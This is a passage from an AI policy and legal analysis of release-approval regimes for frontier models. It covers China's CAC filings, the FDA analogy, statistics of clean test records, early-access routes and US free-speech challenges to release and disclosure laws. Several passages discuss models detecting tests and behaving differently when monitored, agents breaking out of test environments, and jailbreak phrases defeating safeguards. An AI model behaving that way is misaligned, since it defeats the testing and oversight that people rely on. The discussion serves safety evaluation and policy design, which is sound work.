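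The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to complete the filing. The CAC reported 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 748 a year later. It does not publish how many applications it rejected, so these figures do not show how hard it is to pass.

In practice, the service cannot open until the CAC accepts the filing, so the filing is more than a notification. If the CAC refuses it, the company's best legal argument is that the filing is in effect a licence. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's rules cannot create a new licence, and the Interim Measures are rules of that kind.

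The company could ask for an administrative review within 60 days or, in general, sue within six months. A court cannot strike down the Interim Measures, but it can decline to apply a rule that conflicts with a higher law. It can also annul a refusal that lacks evidence, breaks the required procedure or is clearly unreasonable. The agency must prove that its decision was lawful. The CAC could argue that a filing is not a decision a court may review.

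No published judgment on a refused generative AI filing is known. Regulators often ask a company for changes instead of issuing a formal refusal that it could challenge. One employee of a Chinese AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and passed after months of guesswork and adjustment. Suing would also antagonise a regulator with power over the company's other services. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, which has great influence over judges' careers.

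### Who has to prove what

An EU developer must be able to justify its release decision, but it judges its own evidence first. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance but does not conclusively prove it. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard to show that its own method is adequate. After release, the Commission has to justify any restriction. The precautionary principle makes this easier, since the Commission need only show a properly assessed risk, not prove that harm will follow.

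In China, a company must satisfy officials before it can release a service to the public, and it can't go ahead if they don't respond. The law shifts the burden of proof to the agency only if the company sues, and hardly any company in this position has reason to sue. If the test results for a new chatbot were inconclusive, an EU developer could release it and defend that decision later, while a Chinese developer would have to keep testing.

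The difference between the EU and Chinese rules largely disappears for published weights. The EU treats publishing the weights of such a model as a release, but a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. China's filing rules apply to services, so a company can generally publish a model's weights without first proving anything to the CAC.

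## How far drug approval is a model for AI

American drug law requires sellers to prove that a drug is safe before they sell it. Scholars proposed the same rule for software several years before chatbots became popular. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed that a federal agency approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. Developers would have to show that their product was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

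### The case for copying the FDA

Tutt mainly argues that learning algorithms, like drugs, are hard to judge from outside. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, once answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities, and its engineers could only guess why. Buyers cannot assess such a product, and lawsuits after an accident are slow and depend on tracing the harm to someone.

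Tutt also relies on history. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous antifreeze without testing the mixture. More than 100 people died, and the following year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. Congress tightened the rules again after thalidomide. Tutt wanted a regulator for algorithms before the equivalent disaster. This history is somewhat one-sided, because delays to useful drugs usually don't cause the scandals that harmful drugs do.

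The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied the idea to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, it concluded that these models are at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel. It recommended requiring approval before a model goes on the market, partly because officials learn from each application what can go wrong. Regulators could begin with light requirements and a lot of disclosure, then set firm pass marks as standards develop. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges governments to consider approval seriously, but recommends several preparatory steps first.

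Hatheway contrasts drug trials under an FDA framework with AI testing behind closed doors. Drug companies also run and pay for most of their own trials, so the difference is the FDA's oversight. The FDA sees the trial plan before the first patient gets the drug, can inspect the data, and knows in advance which result will count as success. Defining success in advance is probably the easiest of these features to copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists inconsistent criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem in the field, and OpenAI published no pass mark that would explain why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2.

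### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. They argue that this works for drugs under particular conditions. The regulator can identify the product, a specific molecule, and the company behind it, and knows when trials are taking place. Selling a new drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products. Most of the likely harms are also familiar. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability.

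In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell thought that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions, though it could later. They were most worried about enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of many of the feared harms, and there might be others that nobody had imagined. They compared this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

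Two years later, AI meets some of the conditions. Regulators can easily identify the companies because there are few frontier laboratories. Testers can now look for some specific harms, such as agents breaking out of a test environment. But officials still see little of what happens inside a company before release.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on Substack, objects that approval favours the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, which is the same concentration that critics expect approval to protect.

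The essay also claims that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because it might slow progress across the whole economy. That is possible, but AI customers can usually keep using the previous model while they wait, whereas a patient who needs an experimental drug may have no alternative.

Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the June order did not create an FDA for AI, despite Hassett's comparison, because it neither requires testing nor provides a veto. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objected that the earlier draft relied on classified testing by the NSA, whereas the FDA was created by Congress, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian group, nevertheless thinks the signed order may have created an FDA for AI in practice, with obscure standards that officials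 could use to punish companies they dislike.

Both criticisms can be right. If officials have an informal veto, a developer facing an unfair refusal has much less protection than a drug company would, and the public learns less. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* stresses that drug developers must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency then reworks for public release.

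### Matching the phases

Health researchers already test AI in stages that resemble drug trials. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), testing begins with the base model, moves on to a particular product, and often ends with a pilot, a staged rollout or a shadow trial. In a shadow trial, the model runs alongside the existing workflow, and the organisation initially records its outputs without acting on them (*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes releasing foundation models to a small group, such as vetted researchers, as the counterpart of a clinical trial.

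| Drug development | Nearest counterpart for a frontier model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The developer's own tests in a closed environment | The model may escape, or thieves may copy it |
| Phase 1: safety in a few people | A few outside testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | There is no dose to raise gradually, and the testers are not the people most at risk |
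| Phase 2: effect on one disease | A pilot or shadow trial of one use | Success in one use is weak evidence about others |
| Phase 3: large trial with a comparison group | Staged rollout to many more users | Nothing corresponds to the comparison group when the victims are not users |
| Approval before sale | A gate before general release | Nothing corresponds in US or EU law, which lets developers release frontier models without approval |
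| Monitoring and recall | Usage monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal of a hosted model | Nothing corresponds to a recall after the developer publishes the weights |

Phase 3 is the part of drug testing that carries over least well to AI. A developer can give a new model to half its customers and compare the two halves, but the comparison could miss the harm from a cyberattack because the victims may not be customers at all.

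Drug law is also a poor guide to when control should begin. A company can usually make a new molecule in its laboratory without the FDA's permission, but needs permission before giving it to a person. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, but a model's weights are worth stealing. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) therefore considers requiring approval for training as well as for release, and would have developers make a safety case before development begins, which would be stricter than drug law. At that point a developer could describe its security and testing plans, but would know little about how the finished model will behave.

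### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, although there are exceptions, such as antibiotics that encourage resistant bacteria. That person can consent and hopes to benefit, so the regulator can weigh benefits and risks for the same patient. A frontier model can benefit its user while harming a stranger who has not consented. This strengthens the case for public control but weakens the case for small early trials. A phase 1 trial with 80 subjects can injure about 80 people, but one of 80 early users of a model could use it to attack thousands. Who the users are therefore matters more in the early stages of an AI release than how many there are.

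Drug regulators also face deliberate misuse. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin introduced tablets that were harder to crush and inject, and some people who misused the drug switched to heroin. But most injuries from medicines are unintentional. People who attack AI models, by contrast, study the safeguards and share methods that work, so a safeguard can pass every test and fail a month later, even though the model has not changed.

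The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, so each trial can test a specific use. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that FDA-style review fits particular applications best, because it may be impossible to list a base model's possible harms in advance. For base models, it suggested that financial regulators' approach to system-wide risk might be more useful.

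The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes two stages of approval. A model would first need general approval, and a company that wanted to use it in an energy system, for example, would then also need the energy regulator's approval. This division of work is sensible because no regulator can test a model for everything, but one can test whether it would seriously help someone cause any of a short list of catastrophes, such as biological attacks.

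Even for AI products with a narrow medical purpose, the FDA often accepts much less evidence than it demands for drugs. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined all the AI devices that the agency had cleared or approved by December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. One reason is that many devices qualify by resembling an earlier one. Anyone proposing an FDA for AI should therefore specify whether they mean the agency's rules for drugs or its rules for AI devices.

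A molecule also stays the same for as long as a company sells it, while developers may replace a model within weeks. Customers change models too, by fine-tuning them or connecting them to other software, and regulators would have to decide when the result counts as a new product. For medical devices, the FDA partly addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, in which the company must list the authorised changes to the model and its data before shipping (*ClinGuard*, 2026). This works for changes the company can foresee. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that the FDA monitors devices less well after authorisation than it reviews them beforehand, which is a serious weakness for products that keep changing.

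Biosimilars, near copies of complex biological medicines, suggest a faster way to review small updates to AI models. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that laboratory comparison with the original can make another trial in patients unnecessary, and that the FDA should match the evidence it requires to the remaining uncertainty. The principle is reasonable for AI, but nobody can yet compare two models' weights and reliably conclude that the models will behave alike. A minor version number doesn't guarantee similar behavior either, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

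Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This could happen even if nobody intended it, because training can reward good behaviour in tests. The closest precedent is probably Volkswagen, which installed software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the scandal as a warning against relying on a single check.

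*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one way to check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being monitored. The researchers told a model in some tests that they were monitoring it and in others that they were not, then compared how often attacks succeeded. A large difference would be a clear warning. A small one is less informative, because a model that can recognise tests may recognise this one too.

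AI models are updated often and have no single use, which mainly makes approval slower and more expensive. Attackers who adapt and models that detect when they are being tested are harder problems, because they can make a good test result almost worthless.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers observe no serious event in *n* uses of a product. If each use independently has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

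(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A drug trial with 3,000 subjects and no serious injuries rules out, with 95% confidence, an injury rate above 1 in 1,000. If 50,000 people later take the drug, there could still be about 50 injuries. A popular AI model that completes a million test sessions without a serious event could still have a rate of 3 in a million, or about 3,000 events in a billion sessions. Lowering that upper bound to three events would take a billion clean test sessions, far more than any developer could run before release.

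The formula also assumes that later uses resemble the tested ones and that one failure does not make another more likely. This is roughly true of most drug injuries, because one patient's liver damage does not cause another's. Attackers break both assumptions. Suppose one ordinary session in 10 billion contains a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards. A test of a million ordinary sessions has only a 0.01% chance of including it. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it in every session, and if they publish it, thousands of others can do the same that day.

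Hiring people to attack the model gives better evidence, but this evidence is also limited. Anthropic's paid testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in 1,000 hours. If each hour counted as an independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as three discoveries per 1,000 hours under the formula. A thousand attackers could put in that much work in one hour. In practice the hours are not independent, because attackers learn from earlier attempts and from each other.

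It is more useful to measure how much skilled effort an attack takes. The safety-testing company UL already does this for safes. A TL-30 rating means the door withstood 30 minutes of attack with tools. A regulator could require a similar test for AI safeguards, though it would have to be repeated as attackers improved.

Repeating a test also helps less with AI than with drugs. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* explains that requiring two trials instead of one cuts the chance of a false positive for an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to six in 10,000. The chances multiply (0.025 × 0.025) because a lucky result in one trial does not make another more likely. The FDA nevertheless made one trial with confirmatory evidence its default in February 2026. If two laboratories test an AI model with the same known attacks, or if the model recognises both tests,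 the second good result adds little to the first.

Much of the evidence has to come after release, because earlier tests cannot show that a rate of harm is very low. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug-safety databases as a model for monitoring the capabilities of AI systems in use. A regulator would run the reporting system, partly because the company deploying the AI might have reasons to hide a problem. The regulator would look for rare but severe cases among many minor ones.

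A developer that hosts its own model can observe how people use it more closely than a drug company can observe patients. But a patient with a rash usually knows which drugs she took, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model was involved. Companies may also neglect follow-up duties once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

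### An early-access route for AI

A strict gate needs an exception for people who cannot wait. Drug law provides one through expanded access, and an AI version could have five conditions:

- **Need.** The applicant faces a specific, serious harm that will probably occur before general release.
- **No substitute.** No released model or available specialist can prevent the harm in time.
- **Contained risk.** Named people use the model on the developer's servers, for one purpose and a fixed period. The developer logs their requests and can cut them off, and nobody outside receives the weights.
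- **Developer's consent.** The developer may refuse, as a drug manufacturer may.
- **Reporting.** The applicant and the developer promptly tell the regulator about results, failures and misuse.

The limits on risk should be stricter for AI than in drug law, because a patient who takes an experimental drug has accepted the danger, while the people a misused model might harm have not. The regulator should also be able to answer urgent requests within hours, as the FDA can by telephone.

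A hospital's security team might request access to an unreleased model after criminals lock its patient records. The need is obvious, but the team must still show that a released model cannot do the job, perhaps because its filter blocks questions about the criminals' software. The team should use the unreleased model only from clean computers outside the hospital's network, since the criminals may still be inside that network and could steal the team's login. If the developer agrees and the team reports what happens, the regulator should probably approve the request.

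A software firm that wants the same model to finish a product two months early should not qualify, even if it accepts every security condition. It would lose only time and some revenue by waiting, and it can keep using the models already on sale.

In this second case, the developer's consent would offer little protection. Drug manufacturers often refuse early access, but an AI developer would usually welcome another paying customer. Under the FDA's rule on charging for investigational drugs (section 312.8), a manufacturer that supplies a single patient through expanded access may recover only its direct costs. A similar limit for AI would give developers less reason to present ordinary sales as emergencies.

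### How trusted access differs

Trusted access already has several features of this route. Project Glasswing, for example, combined hosted access, security conditions and feedback from the partners.

However, the two programmes choose their users for almost opposite reasons. Expanded access depends on the patient's need, while trusted access is mainly for organisations whose work protects many other people. These organisations often have large security teams and plenty of alternatives. A bank or an operating-system developer may get the model even if it has not been attacked, so that it can fix flaws before criminals find them.

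A drug helps a patient just as much if everyone else can get it, but a defender gains most from an AI model while attackers do not have it. Admitting more users can therefore reduce the benefit for those already admitted if a new user leaks access. Early access also plays a different role in testing. Drug law requires that it not interfere with trials, whereas the experience of trusted-access users provides much of the evidence for a model's next release.

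Selecting users for their defensive value requires criteria, which the June order lacks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on the functions that applicants perform. These criteria could favour a company that maintains software for thousands of hospitals. A small hospital under attack might not meet them, so it would still require a separate route based on need.

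## Whether a developer could defeat a release rule on free-speech grounds

Unlike a drug company that fails to get approval for a pill, an AI developer can plausibly claim that its product is protected speech, because much of what a model produces is text for people to read. No US court has decided whether the government may require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so a judge would have to reason from cases about encryption, films, park permits and TikTok.

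### Whether a model is speech

The oldest of these cases are about computer code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence to publish its source code. In Bernstein v. US Department of Justice (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled 2–1 in his favour. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal. The panel did not hold that all software is speech. Lawyers can still use its reasoning, but the ruling is not binding because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules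 in 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Junger v. Daley (2000) still binds courts in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it expected the government's rules to face only intermediate scrutiny.

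Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), which is binding in New York, suggests that this protection may be weak. A trial judge had ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take down a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order, because the law targeted what the program did to DVDs rather than the ideas a programmer might get from reading it.

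Publishing a model's weights most closely resembles these cases, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up the weights the way a programmer reads source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argues that weights function mostly as a machine. That is probably right for a company releasing a commercial product. A university laboratory that publishes weights for other researchers to study has a better free-speech claim, because the weights are then part of a scientific exchange.

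For a hosted service, the developer's best precedent is Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The majority said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to adopt a certain tone or refuse certain requests.

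Moody settled less than its language suggests, because the Court only sent both cases back for the lower courts to examine the laws more fully. Three justices considered the discussion of expression non-binding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a company is still expressing itself when an AI system makes its moderation decisions.

The model's output is the hardest part to classify. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The trial judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that they were speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive them. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court will review it because the parties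 agreed to settle in January 2026.

A newer case has not settled the question either. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused a preliminary injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A developer that objects to a release law would be wise to sue soon after it passes.

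Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), argue that it generally does, partly because people use these programs to create their own speech. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), objects that no person chooses or intends the particular words. Salib describes how a model works more accurately, but a court may care more about what people do with the output. A student who asks a chatbot to explain an election is seeking political information, and most judges would hesitate to let the government ban the answer as it would a defective product. Courts will therefore probably find that a release rule affects some protected speech, although the rule may still be constitutional.

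### Whether a release licence is a prior restraint

The government rarely wins when it tries to stop a publication in advance. In New York Times v. United States (1971), it asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart, one of the six, would have stopped publication only if it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

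Evidence about AI models would rarely meet Stewart's test. Claude Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks, which shows that it has a dangerous ability but not that releasing it would surely cause a disaster.

The government did better in United States v. Progressive (1979), in which a trial judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allowed courts to issue such orders, whereas several justices in the Pentagon Papers case stressed that Congress had not authorised the ban. The government dropped the Progressive case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The precedent is weak, but it suggests that officials would be in a stronger position with a statute on model releases than with an executive order.

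Both cases were about a single publication. The main precedent for a system that requires permission every time is Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Maryland convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the system lacked safeguards. It held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then decide promptly.

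The Supreme Court has not set a maximum number of days. In United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs (1971), a case about obscene imports, it read deadlines into a customs statute that had none. Officials had 14 days to start a court case, and the case had to end within 60 days.

Courts apply much looser rules to permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech. Chicago required a permit for events of more than 50 people in its parks, and a group that wanted to legalise marijuana challenged the system. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Freedman's safeguards did not apply. The city needed clear standards that a judge could use to check a refusal, but it did not have to go to court itself when it refused a permit. Park officials had up to 28 days to decide, could refuse only on listed grounds, such as a conflicting booking, and had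 to give reasons.

Whether a release rule falls under Freedman or Thomas depends largely on what its tests measure. Suppose testers let a model run commands on a simulated network and count how often it breaks in. A court would probably call a rule based on this test a rule about function because, as in Corley, the danger comes from what the software does and doesn't depend on anyone reading a message.

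A test for help with biological weapons is harder to defend as a rule about conduct, because the danger comes from a person reading and understanding an answer. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the government defended a ban on training terrorist groups as a rule about conduct. The Court disagreed because the plaintiffs would have broken the law by communicating a message. It applied more demanding scrutiny but still upheld the ban, partly because it deferred to officials' judgement about national security. A narrow rule on biological weapons could therefore survive even if a court treated it as a rule about content.

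Developers could sometimes make a weaker argument, that a rule is content-based if testers have to read the model's answers to score them. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022). It held that a billboard rule was not content-based merely because officials had to read a sign to learn whether it advertised something on the same site.

### What TikTok adds

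If a release rule is content-neutral, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court's most useful recent example is TikTok v. Garland (2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It found the law content-neutral because Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million Americans. It asked whether preventing that collection was an important government interest and whether the law burdened substantially more speech than necessary. The justices unanimously upheld the law, although it could close a service on which millions of people published videos.

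TikTok v. Garland helps the government. The Court did not require the government to choose the least restrictive option, and it accepted a reasonable prediction of harm without waiting for the harm to happen. It also gave weight to TikTok's ability to continue under a new owner. Similarly, a developer that fails a test can add a filter or train the model further and then release it. Customers can meanwhile use its older models, so they lose less than TikTok's users would have.

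A developer would answer that holding back a general-purpose model stops millions of harmless conversations in order to prevent a few dangerous ones. This objection would be strong if a filter would block the dangerous conversations without a ban on the whole model. It would be weaker if testers had defeated the filter, or if the developer planned to publish the weights, since anyone could then remove the filter.

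The TikTok case was also unusual because the law concerned control by a foreign adversary, and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not rely on the government's classified evidence, so a government that defends its refusal to allow a release with results from a secret benchmark could not assume that judges would accept them.

### Making developers publish their results

A release law will usually require some reporting of test results, and making a company publish information also regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards a court might apply, including strict scrutiny and the Central Hudson test. Strict scrutiny is the usual starting point for laws that dictate what someone must say. Under the Central Hudson test, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech such as advertising,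 a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

The easiest test for the government to meet comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. Under this test, the government may require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

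NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) made the word "uncontroversial" much more important. California had required certain clinics that oppose abortion to tell patients about free or low-cost abortions elsewhere. The Court refused to apply Zauderer and ruled against the law. Companies now argue that disputed science is controversial too, and the Ninth Circuit has sometimes agreed. In 2019 it upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones, but it has since ruled against cancer warnings for the chemicals glyphosate and acrylamide.

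Two 2024 Ninth Circuit rulings are especially relevant to AI safety reports. In one, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. In the other, it applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online businesses assess their products' risks to children. That law required businesses to give the assessments to the state's attorney general on request, not to publish them, so keeping a safety report confidential may not protect the law that requires it from a free-speech challenge.

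Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgements. Safety reports usually contain both facts, such as the number of successful attacks in 40 attempts, and judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A duty to submit the model itself for testing raises less of a free-speech problem, because the developer hands over a product and does not have to express a view.

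### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

The first major test of these rules for AI is about training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics for the summary, including where the data came from, how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The developer must post the summary before it offers a new system to Californians, so the law also sets a small condition on release, though it does not require anyone to approve the summary.

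xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued in federal court in California on 29 December 2025. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak, that the law was too vague, and that publishing trade secrets amounted to taking its property without compensation. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction and complained that the law gave competitors "a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

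Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that xAI had described its trade secrets only in general terms, while OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. On free speech, the judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He suggested they might be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the Central Hudson test instead of Zauderer because the law was not aimed at misleading advertisements. He found it too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed. xAI had therefore not shown that it was likely to win, although the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that it eventually would.

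xAI appealed, and the judge paused the case in his own court. In its brief in May, the company argued that the only interest California had given was "consumer curiosity", which even the judge thought insufficient, and that he should not have refused the injunction on the chance that the state might find a better one (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). California replied in July that buyers need the information to compare systems and understand their limitations.

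Several groups supported the state. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the summary to an ingredient list and urged the court to apply Zauderer. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* also argues for a relaxed standard, under which the government may require accurate information about commercial products.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed doubtful about xAI's position and mentioned their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and none is known from early December, so AB 2013 still applies. The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so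 even a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The decisions the judges mentioned support different conclusions. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information about their prices. On climate, Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* reports that the court continued to block two duties because they are probably unconstitutional. One is a duty to report "Scope 3" emissions, which mostly come from a company's suppliers and customers. The other is all of SB 261, which requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change.

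A summary of training data seems more like the drug price reports, because the developer describes facts about its own product, while an AI risk assessment seems more like the climate risk report, because its author has to predict uncertain harms. California could therefore win this case and a law requiring public risk assessments would still be open to a free-speech challenge.

A broad victory for xAI would threaten many laws besides AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names three AI safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois' SB 315. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and information on risks, and the RAISE Act is similar. If the court applied strict scrutiny to every compelled disclosure, developers could probably stop publishing much of what these laws require. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would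 threaten other laws less, because it would depend more on the wording of AB 2013.

If courts applied strict scrutiny to rules requiring public reports, a legislature could still require private tests, or let government testers examine a model and publish the results in the government's own name. But a regulator usually needs the developer to explain how it built and tested a model, and the 2024 ruling on children's risks shows that even a requirement to report confidentially may face strict scrutiny.

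The Supreme Court could change this through the Oregon drug price case, now called PhRMA v. O'Day. The drug companies have asked it to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for a law that aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product (SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*). xAI filed a brief supporting them in March 2026. In June the Court asked for the federal government's views. The Court eventually agrees to hear about 70% to 75% of cases in which it makes that request, according to Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation.

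### Two model statutes

Whether a free-speech challenge succeeds would depend heavily on how the release law is worded. Suppose Congress passes one of the two invented statutes below, and the developer of the fictional model Heron sues.

| | Statute A | Statute B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any that the agency considers advanced |
| Ground for refusal | With its safeguards on, the model breaks into a simulated network in more than 2 of 40 attempts | Release would be against the public interest |
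| Time limit | 30 days, after which the developer may release | None, and the developer must wait |
| Reasons | Written, with the test results | None required |
| Going to court | The developer may sue at once | The developer may sue only after a final refusal |
| Public report | The number of successful attacks | The developer's view of the model's dangers to society |

Statute A would probably survive. Its test measures what the model does, so the government could rely on Corley and Thomas. The 30-day limit is close to the 28 days in Chicago, and the developer may release the model if the agency misses it. The statute does not make the agency go to court after a refusal, which would be a serious defect under Freedman. But in City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts (2004), about licences for adult businesses, the Court accepted ordinary court procedures because the criteria were neutral and did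 not require judging the content of what a business sold.

The developer's best argument against Statute A would be that it holds back the whole model because of one ability. Congress could weaken that argument by letting the developer release Heron with its hacking functions turned off. Congress could also require the agency to seek a court order within a few days of a refusal, so that the statute would meet Freedman's standard if a judge applied it. The public report consists of plain facts about a product, and California's experience suggests that a court would probably allow it.

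Statute B has nearly every fault the courts have criticised. An official could hold back Heron because it gives answers the President dislikes, and a judge would have no standard for detecting this. Like the export rules in Bernstein, the statute sets no deadline. In City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a similarly open-ended permit rule for news racks without first applying for a permit, so Heron's developer might not have to wait for a refusal. The public report would require opinions on contested questions, so the Ninth Circuit would probably apply strict scrutiny to that requirement.

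The government's best defence of Statute B would be that releasing a model is not speech. If a judge agreed, free-speech law would not require deadlines or clear criteria. The government could also ask the court to read limits into the statute, as the Supreme Court did in Thirty-Seven Photographs, though adding a standard for refusal is much harder than adding a deadline.

These arguments can be turned into a rough estimate, although the inputs are judgements and not data. Let *s* be the chance that a court finds that the rule restricts speech, and *u* the chance that the rule survives if so. The chance that it survives a free-speech challenge is then

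(1 − *s*) + *s* · *u*

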